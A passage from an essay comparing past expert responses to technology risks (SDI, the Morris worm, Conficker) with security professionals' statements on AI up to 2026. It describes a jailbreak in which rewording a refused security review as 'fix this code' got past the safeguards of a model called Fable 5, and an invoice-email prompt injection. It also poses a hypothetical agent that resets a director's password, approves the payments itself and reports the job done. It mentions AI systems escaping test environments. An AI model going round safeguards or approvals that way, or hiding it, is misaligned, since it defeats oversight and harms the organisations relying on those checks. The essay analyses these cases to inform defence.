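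This would not be possible with missile defence. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a rehearsal, so the first realistic test would be the war itself, and the battle would be over before a programmer could fix anything. The designers would not know what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like, or which of their own sensors and communication links would survive the first minutes. Parnas argued that even if the software happened to be correct, nobody could know this in advance, so no government could safely rely on it. He repeated the point to a congressional committee that December (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

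Other members of the panel told the *Los Angeles Times* that Parnas had judged a developing concept too hastily, and that the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. The panel, by then known as the Eastport Study Group, issued its report the following winter. *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that the necessary computing and software were within reach. The group wanted the Pentagon to design the whole defence around what software could do, using loosely connected parts that could work and be tested more or less independently.

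This was a serious reply, because small independent parts are much easier to test than one enormous program. But it addressed whether engineers could build the system and did not answer Parnas's main objection, since nobody could test even a loosely connected defence against an enemy's real decoys and jamming.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) gave the critics an organisation. Computer scientists in California had founded it a few years earlier because they feared that a computer error might start a nuclear war. In October 1985, its Boston chapter and MIT's computer science laboratory held a public debate in which Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT faced two members of the panel, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz. CPSR had no power over the programme, but it let computer scientists make a technical case together and gave journalists someone to call.

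Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois went further and circulated a pledge not to seek or accept money from the SDI office. Thousands of academics had signed by the middle of 1986. Such a pledge is more convincing than a letter because the signatories give something up, though the sacrifice is small for those who never wanted the money. But it can't stop a programme that has other people to hire, and the government carried on without Parnas and the signatories.

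### The Morris worm and the first response team, 1988

On the evening of November 2, 1988, a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began spreading across the early internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. This one exploited four weaknesses, including passwords it could guess. Within hours it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected computers, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

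Nobody was in charge of dealing with the worm. Programmers at MIT, Berkeley and the University of Utah each took it apart. But they depended on the network the worm had clogged, and a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* describes how William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two computer scientists at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, spent 72 hours checking these groups' fixes and passing them on.

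Six days later, Scherlis and Squires sent the head of DARPA a memo proposing a permanent team, with staff on call around the clock. On November 14, twelve days after the worm appeared, the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) opened at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Morris Worm*, an FBI history page, says the Defense Department directed the team's creation.

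DARPA could move this fast because it already had the money and a suitable institute to host the team. It also didn't have to persuade competitors to cooperate, because most people on the network were collaborators and many knew each other.

The founders expected other organisations to want their own teams, and in 1990 a worldwide association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), began to connect them. It came to represent more than 300 teams in 68 countries. Scherlis thought a network of teams was better than one central team, because "nobody would trust that team sufficiently". The Pittsburgh team has since moved largely into research and training, but it also became a go-between for coordinated disclosure, with secure channels to about 800 software makers. Of the four cases here, this one produced the most durable institutions for practitioners.

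### The Conficker Working Group, 2008 to 2010

Twenty years later, the internet was far too big for two officials to coordinate. On October 23, 2008, Microsoft issued an urgent patch for a flaw in Windows. Many owners did not install it, and on November 21 a worm called Conficker began to spread through the unpatched machines. It soon infected millions of computers and joined them into a botnet, a group of computers that one person can control remotely.

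A botnet's controller needs a way to send it instructions. Older botnets looked for instructions at a few dozen fixed addresses, which defenders learned to block. Conficker instead used a formula to generate 250 new, meaningless domain names every day, and each infected computer tried to contact them. Its author could run the same formula, register just one of that day's names and put instructions there.

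Researchers analyzed the worm's code and recovered the formula, so they could also work out the names in advance. If they registered every name first, the infected computers would contact them instead of the author, which would let them count the computers and block the author's instructions. But they had to do this every day for as long as infected computers remained, because the author could use any name they missed.

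The security firm FireEye had already tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, but it ran short of money after about two weeks, and the criminals took their botnet back. Piscitello (2010) explains in *Conficker Summary and Review* that in early 2009 a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering about 500 Conficker names a day, at first with its own money. On January 28, it asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Meanwhile, Microsoft was calling the registries, the companies that keep the master lists of names ending in .com, .biz and so on.

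Many of the people involved happened to be going to the same conference in Atlanta on February 3, and they agreed on a plan there. Researchers would send each registry a daily list of domain names to block, and ICANN would waive its fees. Microsoft announced the coalition on February 12 and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. The Conficker Working Group came to include Symantec, McAfee, Kaspersky and Trend Micro, which sold competing antivirus products. The group kept the data at the Georgia Institute of Technology because its members regarded a university as neutral. China's national registry also blocked the names on its list.

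Within weeks, the worm's author responded with a new version that, from April 1, would generate 50,000 domain names a day across the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to get the registries for all those countries to cooperate, and some wanted a court order first. In March, volunteers overlooked two or three names from the older lists, which helped the author move nearly a million computers to the new version.

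Television crews were waiting on April 1, but nothing happened because the group had blocked every domain name. A week later, the author sent out an update anyway. The new version let infected computers pass files directly to each other, so it no longer depended on domain names. The update installed a spam program and fake security warnings meant to frighten people into paying. The author appears to have stopped after that.

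The fullest account of what went wrong is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The Department of Homeland Security commissioned it, and it rests on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft. All but one thought the group had at least partly succeeded in preventing a major attack. Members were likely to judge their own work favorably, but their view has some outside support. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) relays the journalist Mark Bowden's conclusion that Ukrainian criminals built the botnet and then found it "too hot to use". If so, being watched by hundreds of experts may have deterred them as much as losing the domain names did.

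Members acknowledged several failures. At least five million computers were still infected, and some called the cleanup an "absolute failure". Law enforcement had not identified the author. The US government took information from the group and gave little back. Volunteers did much of the work at night and on weekends, grew exhausted and struggled to find time to double-check their lists. Several wanted a few paid staff. One member thought that Zeus, a malware family, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

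The group never became a standing body. Its members did not want one to manage every threat, preferring small groups that form when needed and draw on shared tools and contacts. ICANN did create a formal procedure for registries to request exemptions from their contracts in an emergency. Bekker reported in 2019 that the worm might still control as many as 500,000 computers.

### Who convened, who paid and who had control

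| Case | Trigger | Convenor | Time from trigger to action | Who paid | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' worries about their own experiments, summer 1973 | Berg, for the National Academy of Sciences | About a year to the moratorium, 20 months to Asilomar | US research funders | NIH guidelines, still in force in 2026 |
| Missile defence | Parnas's invitation to the panel, May 1985 | Nobody at first, then CPSR | Under two months to his resignation | The SDI office paid the panel; critics were mostly volunteers | Parnas's essays and the panel's reply |
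| Morris worm | The worm, November 2, 1988 | DARPA | 12 days | US government | CERT, and later FIRST |
| Conficker | The worm, November 21, 2008 | Microsoft, ICANN and the registries | About ten weeks | Members and their employers; ICANN waived fees | ICANN's emergency procedure |

The two worms led to joint action faster than the biologists' worries did, probably because nobody had to argue about whether the worms were real. But joint action took about six times as long against Conficker as against the Morris worm, although the profession was much larger and more experienced by then. In 1988, one agency could pay for a response and decide where to base it, whereas in 2009 companies had to volunteer, and a small firm bought domain names with its own money until they did.

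Control matters even more for the comparison with AI. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written partly with AI risk in mind, examines how easily the scientists could delay their research. Delay was easier than it is for most technologies, because the people who might cause the harm ran the laboratories and could comply with the moratorium by not doing certain experiments. A funding agency could then enforce the rules. The registries in the Conficker group also had control, since they decided who could have a domain name.

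Most security experts do not build frontier AI, so training would continue even if every CISO in the world signed a moratorium on training more powerful models. Only the frontier developers could hold a true equivalent of Asilomar, and they have far more money at stake than Stanford had in its patent.

On the problem of AI that acts against its developers' intentions, security experts are in a position closer to Parnas's. They can decline to work on a system or explain in public why nobody should trust it. Part of his argument applies here too, because nobody can realistically test a model that can tell a test from real use. But when AI systems broke out of their test environments in 2026, it was the developers who could halt the tests.

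An emergency coalition is much better suited to AI-enabled attacks. The defenders already run the networks under attack, and software makers can patch the flaws without an AI company's permission. As with Conficker, though, some computer owners would never install the patches.

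## Was the profession slow? Statements on AI from 2018 to mid-2026

Security specialists put their names to public warnings about AI as early as 2018, but until 2026 they did so a few at a time, and mostly in projects that others had organised.

### Guests in other people's projects, 2018 to 2024

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism met for a workshop at Oxford University. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the resulting report, came out a year later and described how criminals and governments might misuse AI within about five years. Attackers had previously had to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and spending hours on a convincing message to one victim. The group expected AI to do the laborious part, so that attackers could send convincing messages to many people. They also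 predicted automated hacking and the poisoning of training data, both of which have since happened.

Eleven of the 26 authors worked at two institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that mostly researched threats to humanity's future. Three worked at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Only two, Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson, worked for a security company, Endgame. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could arguably be counted with them because he had helped found a free service that lets websites encrypt their traffic.

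Two or three out of 26 is a reasonable share for a report that also covered drones and propaganda, but security people were clearly not in charge of it. Brundage and colleagues wanted more of them involved, and advised AI researchers to learn "from and with the cybersecurity community", especially by trying red teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses, and a form of coordinated disclosure for flaws in AI. They left out unintended harm, which they regarded as a matter for AI safety researchers.

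The next warnings came from the AI field. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. The leading companies ignored the request, according to Otto, the editor of the security news site CyberScoop. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

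A few well-known security figures were among them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Dawn Song of Berkeley as the most cited scholar in computer security. Martin Hellman, who invented public-key cryptography with Whitfield Diffie, and Audrey Tang, the chair of Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists signatories under "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Song is in the first group and Hellman and Tang are in the second, so the list does not show that anyone signed as a security expert.

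Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and probably the profession's best-known writer, signed too and regretted it within days. On June 1, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he didn't believe AI could drive humanity extinct. He had read the statement as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought deserved serious effort but not panic, and he agreed with that comparison. The headlines were all about extinction, and he admitted he should have paid more attention to that word. He did worry about AI that controls physical machines, because one flaw can let an attacker break every machine of the same kind. He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

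He did not stick to this. Five weeks later, his name was on the European scientists' letter against message scanning. That letter was about how well a particular technology works, which cryptographers could judge from experience, whereas signing the extinction statement meant endorsing a forecast about machines that did not exist yet. We can't tell from one signatory's second thoughts how others felt, but his experience shows how hundreds of people can sign a one-sentence statement without much agreement on what it means.

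In March 2024, AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT published an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish outsiders for testing AI systems in good faith. More than a hundred researchers, journalists and others signed it. The companies' terms of service often forbade tests that would reveal dangerous behaviour, so a tester could lose an account or face a lawsuit. Although AI researchers organised the letter, the idea came from security, where independent hackers had fought for the same promise from software makers for decades.

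### The order of June 12, 2026

By April 2026, AI models had become so good at finding vulnerabilities that Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had similar tools. On June 9, Anthropic released two newer models that shared the same underlying system, Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, and security professionals joked about this on launch day.

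Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company, tested the safeguards and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around them. The best description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and creator of Microsoft's first scheme for paying hackers who report vulnerabilities, whom Anthropic had asked for her opinion of Amazon's findings. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added code with planted flaws, and asked Fable to review it all for security issues. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then took several more steps by hand to turn its answers into scripts that test whether a patch works.

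A model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for a way in. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They told him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models, not just Anthropic's.

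At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent a letter barring Anthropic from giving any foreign national access without the government's approval. US export rules treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the country much like shipping it abroad, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Herrera and Nolan called this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

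### A letter in two days

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the reply, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. He and the other signatories published it on June 14 and addressed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

Their main premise was that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi 2.7, a free Chinese model, could do what Amazon had got Fable to do. The signatories also denied that this was an offensive ability, since programmers review code for flaws every day. They argued that AI had been finding bugs and writing exploits at a superhuman level since 2025, so defenders urgently needed it to repair decades of old code. They believed the best freely available Chinese models were only months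 behind the American ones and suspected that China's government had better private models.

They did not reject regulation altogether. Stamos discussed the letter with Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, who read out its four conditions for any rules:

1. The rules should rest on scientific evaluations, with input from industry and academia.
2. They should come out of a democratic rule-making process.
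3. Officials should enforce them openly and fairly, and give companies time to fix a problem.
4. Officials should restrict models no more than public safety requires.

The order clearly failed the third condition, because 90 minutes isn't long enough to retrain a classifier. The conditions deal more with procedure than with where the danger begins, but Stamos suggested a threshold in the interview. He would restrict a model's ability to build complete, working exploit chains but let it find individual bugs.

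The list of names grew quickly. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported over 40 by Sunday evening, and *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported about 100 by Monday afternoon. SC Media counted 126, of whom at least 26 were current or former CISOs or chief security officers and 21 were chief executives. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, published around Tuesday, put the total at nearly 150. That is a tiny part of a workforce of about five million, but it includes many people the rest would recognise.

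### Who signed, and what they had at stake

Many signatories had money at stake. Stamos is chief product officer of Corridor, a startup that sells AI security. Other signatories included the chief executives of Sophos, VulnCheck and Socket, which sell security products, and a founder of Veracode. Some worked for Google, Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom. Companies like these use the best models in their products or their own defences, and a rule that punished Anthropic for Fable's bug-fixing could also have been applied to their other suppliers. Moussouris runs a firm that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. These interests don't make the signatories' technical claims wrong, and it would be hard to find 26 CISOs who don't need good security tools.

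They argued that keeping Fable available served the public interest because AI helps whoever finds a flaw first. Taking it away would slow down the people who protect hospitals and power companies, while criminals and foreign governments could keep using other models. Stamos also told Hendrix that the order made American AI unreliable for everyone who builds on it. He said that when aviation regulators ground a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again, whereas Anthropic knew neither.

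Moussouris had dealt with a badly written export rule before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list, in wording so broad that it also covered reporting a vulnerability to a foreign company or helping one recover from an attack. She was one of the technical experts who spent years negotiating exemptions. In June 2026, she joked about printing Amazon's three-word request on T-shirts and labelling them munitions. Kahn recalled that in 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back put encryption code on a T-shirt and encouraged people to wear it across the border in defiance of export rules.

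The letter had weaknesses, though. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security firm Embroidery, told SC Media that its statements contradicted each other. If other models are just as good, defenders have lost little because they can use those, and if Fable is much better, attackers would want it too. The signatories could reply that Amazon's jailbreak unlocked only common abilities, while Fable looked promising for other work, such as automatically detecting intruders. That is consistent, but Fable had been public for less than four days, so nobody had much evidence of how useful it was. Stamos himself called it lucky that the model disappeared before companies depended on it.

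Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of changing their story to suit their sales. In flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, he named four people, including Moussouris, who had also signed or contributed to an emergency briefing in April that treated AI-driven attacks as a sudden and drastic change. I think this charge is partly right. Somebody can believe that AI hacking is dangerous and that one company's model adds little to the danger. But it's harder to reconcile calling bug-finding an attacker's weapon in April with insisting in June that it shouldn't count as offensive at all. Ottenheimer also pointed out that several prominent supporters of the briefing, including former heads of government cyber agencies and Schneier, hadn't signed the letter, though Schneier's name did appear on a later version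 of the list.

The most serious problem is that hardly any of the signatories had read Amazon's report. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had, and wrote that her colleagues signed without seeing it. They relied on her account and on Anthropic's, and Anthropic had chosen her. The cryptographers of 1997 took four months and analysed the government's published requirements themselves. The signatories of June 2026 acted faster and with less scrutiny, although they could hardly have analysed a document that nobody would show them.

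### Why the government acted, and how it ended

The Commerce Department's letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on social media that weekend that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify a recall.

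Officials had other worries. Herrera and Nolan relayed a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government had approved the list. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. Some news accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such links. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The signatories' letter answered the jailbreak argument but could do little about a loss of trust in Anthropic.

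They also could not count on the administration to be receptive. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's choice of her may have made matters worse.

Anthropic engineers reached Washington within two days of the order. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government ran its own tests, and that the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rejected Anthropic's first changes. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

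The signatories got the reversal they asked for, but it came with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Her first prediction was too pessimistic, at least for this technique, but her second was right. She later complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders along with attackers.

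The technical premise held up fairly well. Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but they match what Moussouris had found in the report. The broader claim about Mythos-class models had less support, since Anthropic wrote in the same post that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

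The letter probably didn't change the outcome. According to the official, agencies approved the models one by one as Anthropic improved the safeguards, and signatures played no part. Along with complaints from allied governments and politicians, the letter may have made the order more embarrassing to defend. Senator Mark Warner, for example, called for a legal framework with clear rules (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). As in the encryption disputes, the experts were on the same side as a large company that did most of the bargaining.

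### Compared with other professions

| Group | What they responded to | Statement | Time taken | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers and technology leaders | GPT-4, released March 14, 2023 | Pause letter, March 22, 2023 | 8 days | Over 1,000 within days |
| AI scientists, executives and others | Long-term danger from AI | Extinction statement, May 30, 2023 | – | Over 350 at publication |
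| Security leaders | The order of June 12, 2026 | Letter of June 14, 2026 | 2 days | Over 40, then nearly 150 by about June 16 |
| AI company employees | Automated AI research | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 28, 2026 | – | Over 1,100 |
| Fields medallists | AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks | *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, September 11, 2026 | – | 25 |

The security leaders responded fastest, but they had the easiest task. They were responding to a single order, they knew which officials could withdraw it, and they only had to agree that it was a mistake. The others were mostly responding to trends, which have no obvious starting date, so nobody can say precisely how long they took. The employees had to ask the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development, which might slow down their own employers. The mathematicians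 had to admit that AI could now solve major problems in their field and explain why that wasn't the point.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of support. Fewer than 70 people have ever won a Fields Medal, so 25 signatures from medallists represent a large share of the group. The 150 security professionals who signed are a tiny fraction of their profession, but their signatures matter because many of them run security for large companies.

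How slow the profession was depends on the risk, and for AI-enabled attacks "slow" is a little harsh. Stamos said models overtook human bug-finders with roughly the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 generation, released between August and November 2025. The April 2026 briefing followed five to eight months later. That is slow compared with the twelve days it took to set up the first CERT after the Morris worm, but much faster than the four years between the Clipper chip and the cryptographers' report.

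"Slow" is a fairer description of the response to AI systems that cause harm on their own. AI researchers and executives had made that danger a public issue by May 2023, but over the next three years security professionals signed statements individually and issued few joint ones of their own. In June 2026, they organised within two days of losing access to a tool, so lack of time or contacts can't fully explain why they had issued so few joint statements before. The Five Eyes warning, a letter from companies in August and the scientists' letter in October made 2026 much busier than any previous year.

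### The case for quiet work

Many security professionals would object to being judged by how many open letters they signed. They would say their job is to find flaws and write standards, and that they did it. In October 2020, Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and others published a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. OWASP, a volunteer organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, released a list for language models in August 2023. Thousands of people contributed to NIST's draft guidance. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, two governments and several outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, much as Brundage and colleagues had recommended in 2018. By this measure, the profession was early to protect AI systems from attackers, and a list of open letters leaves out most of its work.

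But the June dispute also showed that this work lacked a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Security teams have had one for ordinary vulnerabilities since 2005, so a company and a government can at least argue about the same number. In June, officials thought the jailbreak was a national emergency, while Anthropic considered it a minor finding.

Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners only afterwards. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same and it unlocked only a narrow ability. It might score in the middle on the third, given all the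 manual steps, and high on the fourth, now that the phrase has been in the headlines. If the scale had existed in June, the two sides might still have disagreed, but they would have known what they disagreed about.

The quiet work has roughly the same limits as the letters. It covers attackers who use AI and attackers who target it, but includes much less on models that misbehave without any attacker, and NIST's draft has no separate focus area for them. Stamos had similar priorities. When Hendrix asked him about regulation, he wanted to begin with apps that create fake nude pictures and chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves. He thought the security industry should deal with the cyber risks itself, and mentioned existential harm only as something that "lots of people worry about".

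## Disagreement over what the AI risk is

One explanation for the profession's silence about AI that misbehaves on its own is that security professionals and AI safety researchers are not worried about the same thing. The argument goes like this:

1. People organise around a threat they share.
2. When security professionals hear "AI risk", they think of attackers. AI safety researchers think of the AI system itself.
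3. The two groups therefore have no shared threat, and nobody writes a statement that both would sign.

Even if all of this is true, it does little to explain why security professionals were slow to warn about attackers who use AI. They broadly agree on that danger and didn't need AI safety researchers to warn about it, yet their emergency briefing on it took until April 2026. The argument may better explain the profession's response to AI systems that cause harm without an attacker, which was its slowest.

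### How each group models a threat

A security threat model starts with an adversary who has a goal. Once analysts have identified the adversary, the asset and the vulnerability, they look for the point where blocking the attack takes the fewest resources. No organisation can close every gap, so they give the lowest priority to gaps that nobody has a reason to exploit.

In the argument about misaligned AI, the possible adversary is the system itself rather than a person, even though the system bears nobody any malice. Developers train a system to achieve goals, but they can't list in advance everything they would object to it doing. A capable system tries many ways to reach a goal, and some of them bypass limits that its developers set. The better the system is at searching, the more likely it is to find a way they did not foresee.

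An AI agent with access to company email shows the difference. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the best agents can plan and carry out long series of actions, use other software and remember earlier sessions. Suppose a manufacturer connects one to its accounts department's mailbox and asks it to get all overdue invoices paid by Friday. The finance director has to approve large payments.

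A security analyst would say the assets are the company's money and the contents of the mailbox, and the adversary is a criminal. The criminal uses prompt injection, emailing an invoice with hidden instructions that give a new bank account for a supplier. The agent can't reliably distinguish text it should read from instructions it should follow, so it updates the account number and requests the payment. The analyst would screen incoming mail for hidden instructions and have a person telephone the supplier before any change to bank details.

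An AI safety researcher would consider how the same agent might cause harm with no criminal involved. In one such case, three invoices need approval while the director is on a plane. The approval system sends its password-reset links to a mailbox that the agent can read, so the agent resets the director's password, approves the invoices and reports that the job is done. The invoices were genuine and the suppliers got the right amounts, but the company has lost a safeguard without knowing it. Screening the mail would have found nothing, because no message was malicious. The researcher would want to know why training produced an agent that does this, and whether the agent would have done the same if it could tell that somebody was watching.

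The two analyses agree on permissions, because in both stories the agent can do more than its job requires. The company could keep reset links out of the agent's reach, have the director approve payments on a separate device and store logs where the agent can't edit them. The agent then couldn't approve its own payments, and the criminal's fraud would be easier to catch. Henley Business School's *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?* similarly advises companies to consider what a model has the power to do as well as what it can know.

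Security professionals call someone who misuses legitimate access an insider. The cryptographers of 1997 worried about insiders at the companies that would hold the encryption keys. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) urges researchers who work on AI's goals to borrow from security, including its use of overlapping defences, its refusal to trust any user or component automatically, and its assumption that every system will eventually fail.

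Once the company has fixed the permissions, the analyst can move on, but the safety researcher would still worry because the same model may be working in thousands of other companies, and a better model might find a flaw in the permission system itself. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats a threat as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model, but a threat model alone is a poor way to measure the harm an AI system might do. In the email example, an analyst who starts by asking who the attacker is has no place to record the invoices that the agent approved by itself.

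Some people from both fields already work on this together. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should do next. Its co-authors' employers include the research organisation RAND, the AI security firm Irregular, the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. The experts ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance, and threat models for an AI system that attacks the computers it runs on fifth in cost-effectiveness.

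The agenda also calls for harmonised terminology, but not among its ten most important items, so the experts saw confusion over words as a real but secondary problem. Irregular sells testing and auditing to AI companies, and its staff disclosed that several of the recommendations could bring it business, which is a reason for some caution about the exact ranking. Still, people from both fields could clearly describe a shared threat.

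### How far apart the two groups are

The founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian AI security company, was acting technical director of an AI unit at Australia's signals intelligence agency in 2023 and described security professionals as burnt out on AI in a 2026 forum post. According to the post, vendors had spent more than a decade selling them supposedly revolutionary AI products, many of which did little. Security professionals therefore stopped taking AI seriously and came to see it as either marketing or science fiction.

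Cybersecurity professionals also learn about AI from different sources than safety researchers do. The founder says they read security blogs, watch security channels on YouTube and go to BSides, a series of community-run security conferences, where AI is an increasingly common topic but existential danger is not. The founder thinks this is because employers pay them to deal with other things, not because they reject the idea of existential danger. Students on Mileva's course build a model and watch what happens when somebody manipulates it, and they reportedly finish the course alarmed.

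This is the experience of one founder, who sells the training that the post recommends. The students, or their employers, had also chosen to pay for a course on AI security. The forum marked the post as automatically rejected under its rule against AI-assisted writing. The account may still be true, but it is better treated as a hypothesis to check than as evidence.

The part about hype has some independent support. ITPro's *Executives think AI can supercharge cybersecurity teams* reports a survey by the security company Exabeam in which 71% of security executives said AI had significantly improved their team's productivity, but only 22% of analysts agreed. Those who used the tools every day had less confidence in them. However, an analyst who finds an AI assistant useless for sorting alerts can still fear what a criminal could do with a better model.

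The claim that training changes minds has weaker support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But people who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to read about it, so the survey can't show which came first. None of this evidence is specifically about security staff, either.

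Some of the disagreement comes from what people take "AI safety" to mean. The *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) from Cobalt, a firm that sells security testing, describes the focus of AI safety as stopping AI from generating harmful content, such as inaccurate answers and bias. Software developers seem to understand the term similarly. Those interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) were asked an open question about "AI safety", and they talked about hallucinations, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable output. A practitioner who says that AI safety is somebody else's job may be thinking of chatbots that produce offensive content, and may have no view on systems that escape human control.

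Nicole Carignan of the security firm Darktrace said in Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* that many companies' security teams were stuck on working out what "AI risk" includes.

The academic fields also developed separately. According to Lin and colleagues, AI safety took shape from the mid-2000s around the question of how to ensure that hypothetical systems more intelligent than people would remain beneficial, while computer security focused on protecting existing systems from existing attackers. They cite a 2024 paper in which Qi and colleagues also found that the fields had developed somewhat separately and did not agree on definitions.

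Good measurements of this gap are hard to find. The closest studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, which deals with matters such as bias and fairness:

- *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields.
- *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined how papers in each field treated the other, and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged.

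The gap between AI safety and computer security might be even wider than this one between researchers who publish at the same conferences, since security researchers have conferences of their own. It could also be narrower, because security and safety researchers have less to quarrel about. Until somebody measures the gap, the claim that the two groups mean different things rests mostly on definitions, anecdotes and surveys of neighbouring professions. The claim is probably true of many practitioners, though clearly not of the people who wrote the joint agenda.

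### Whether people need to share a threat

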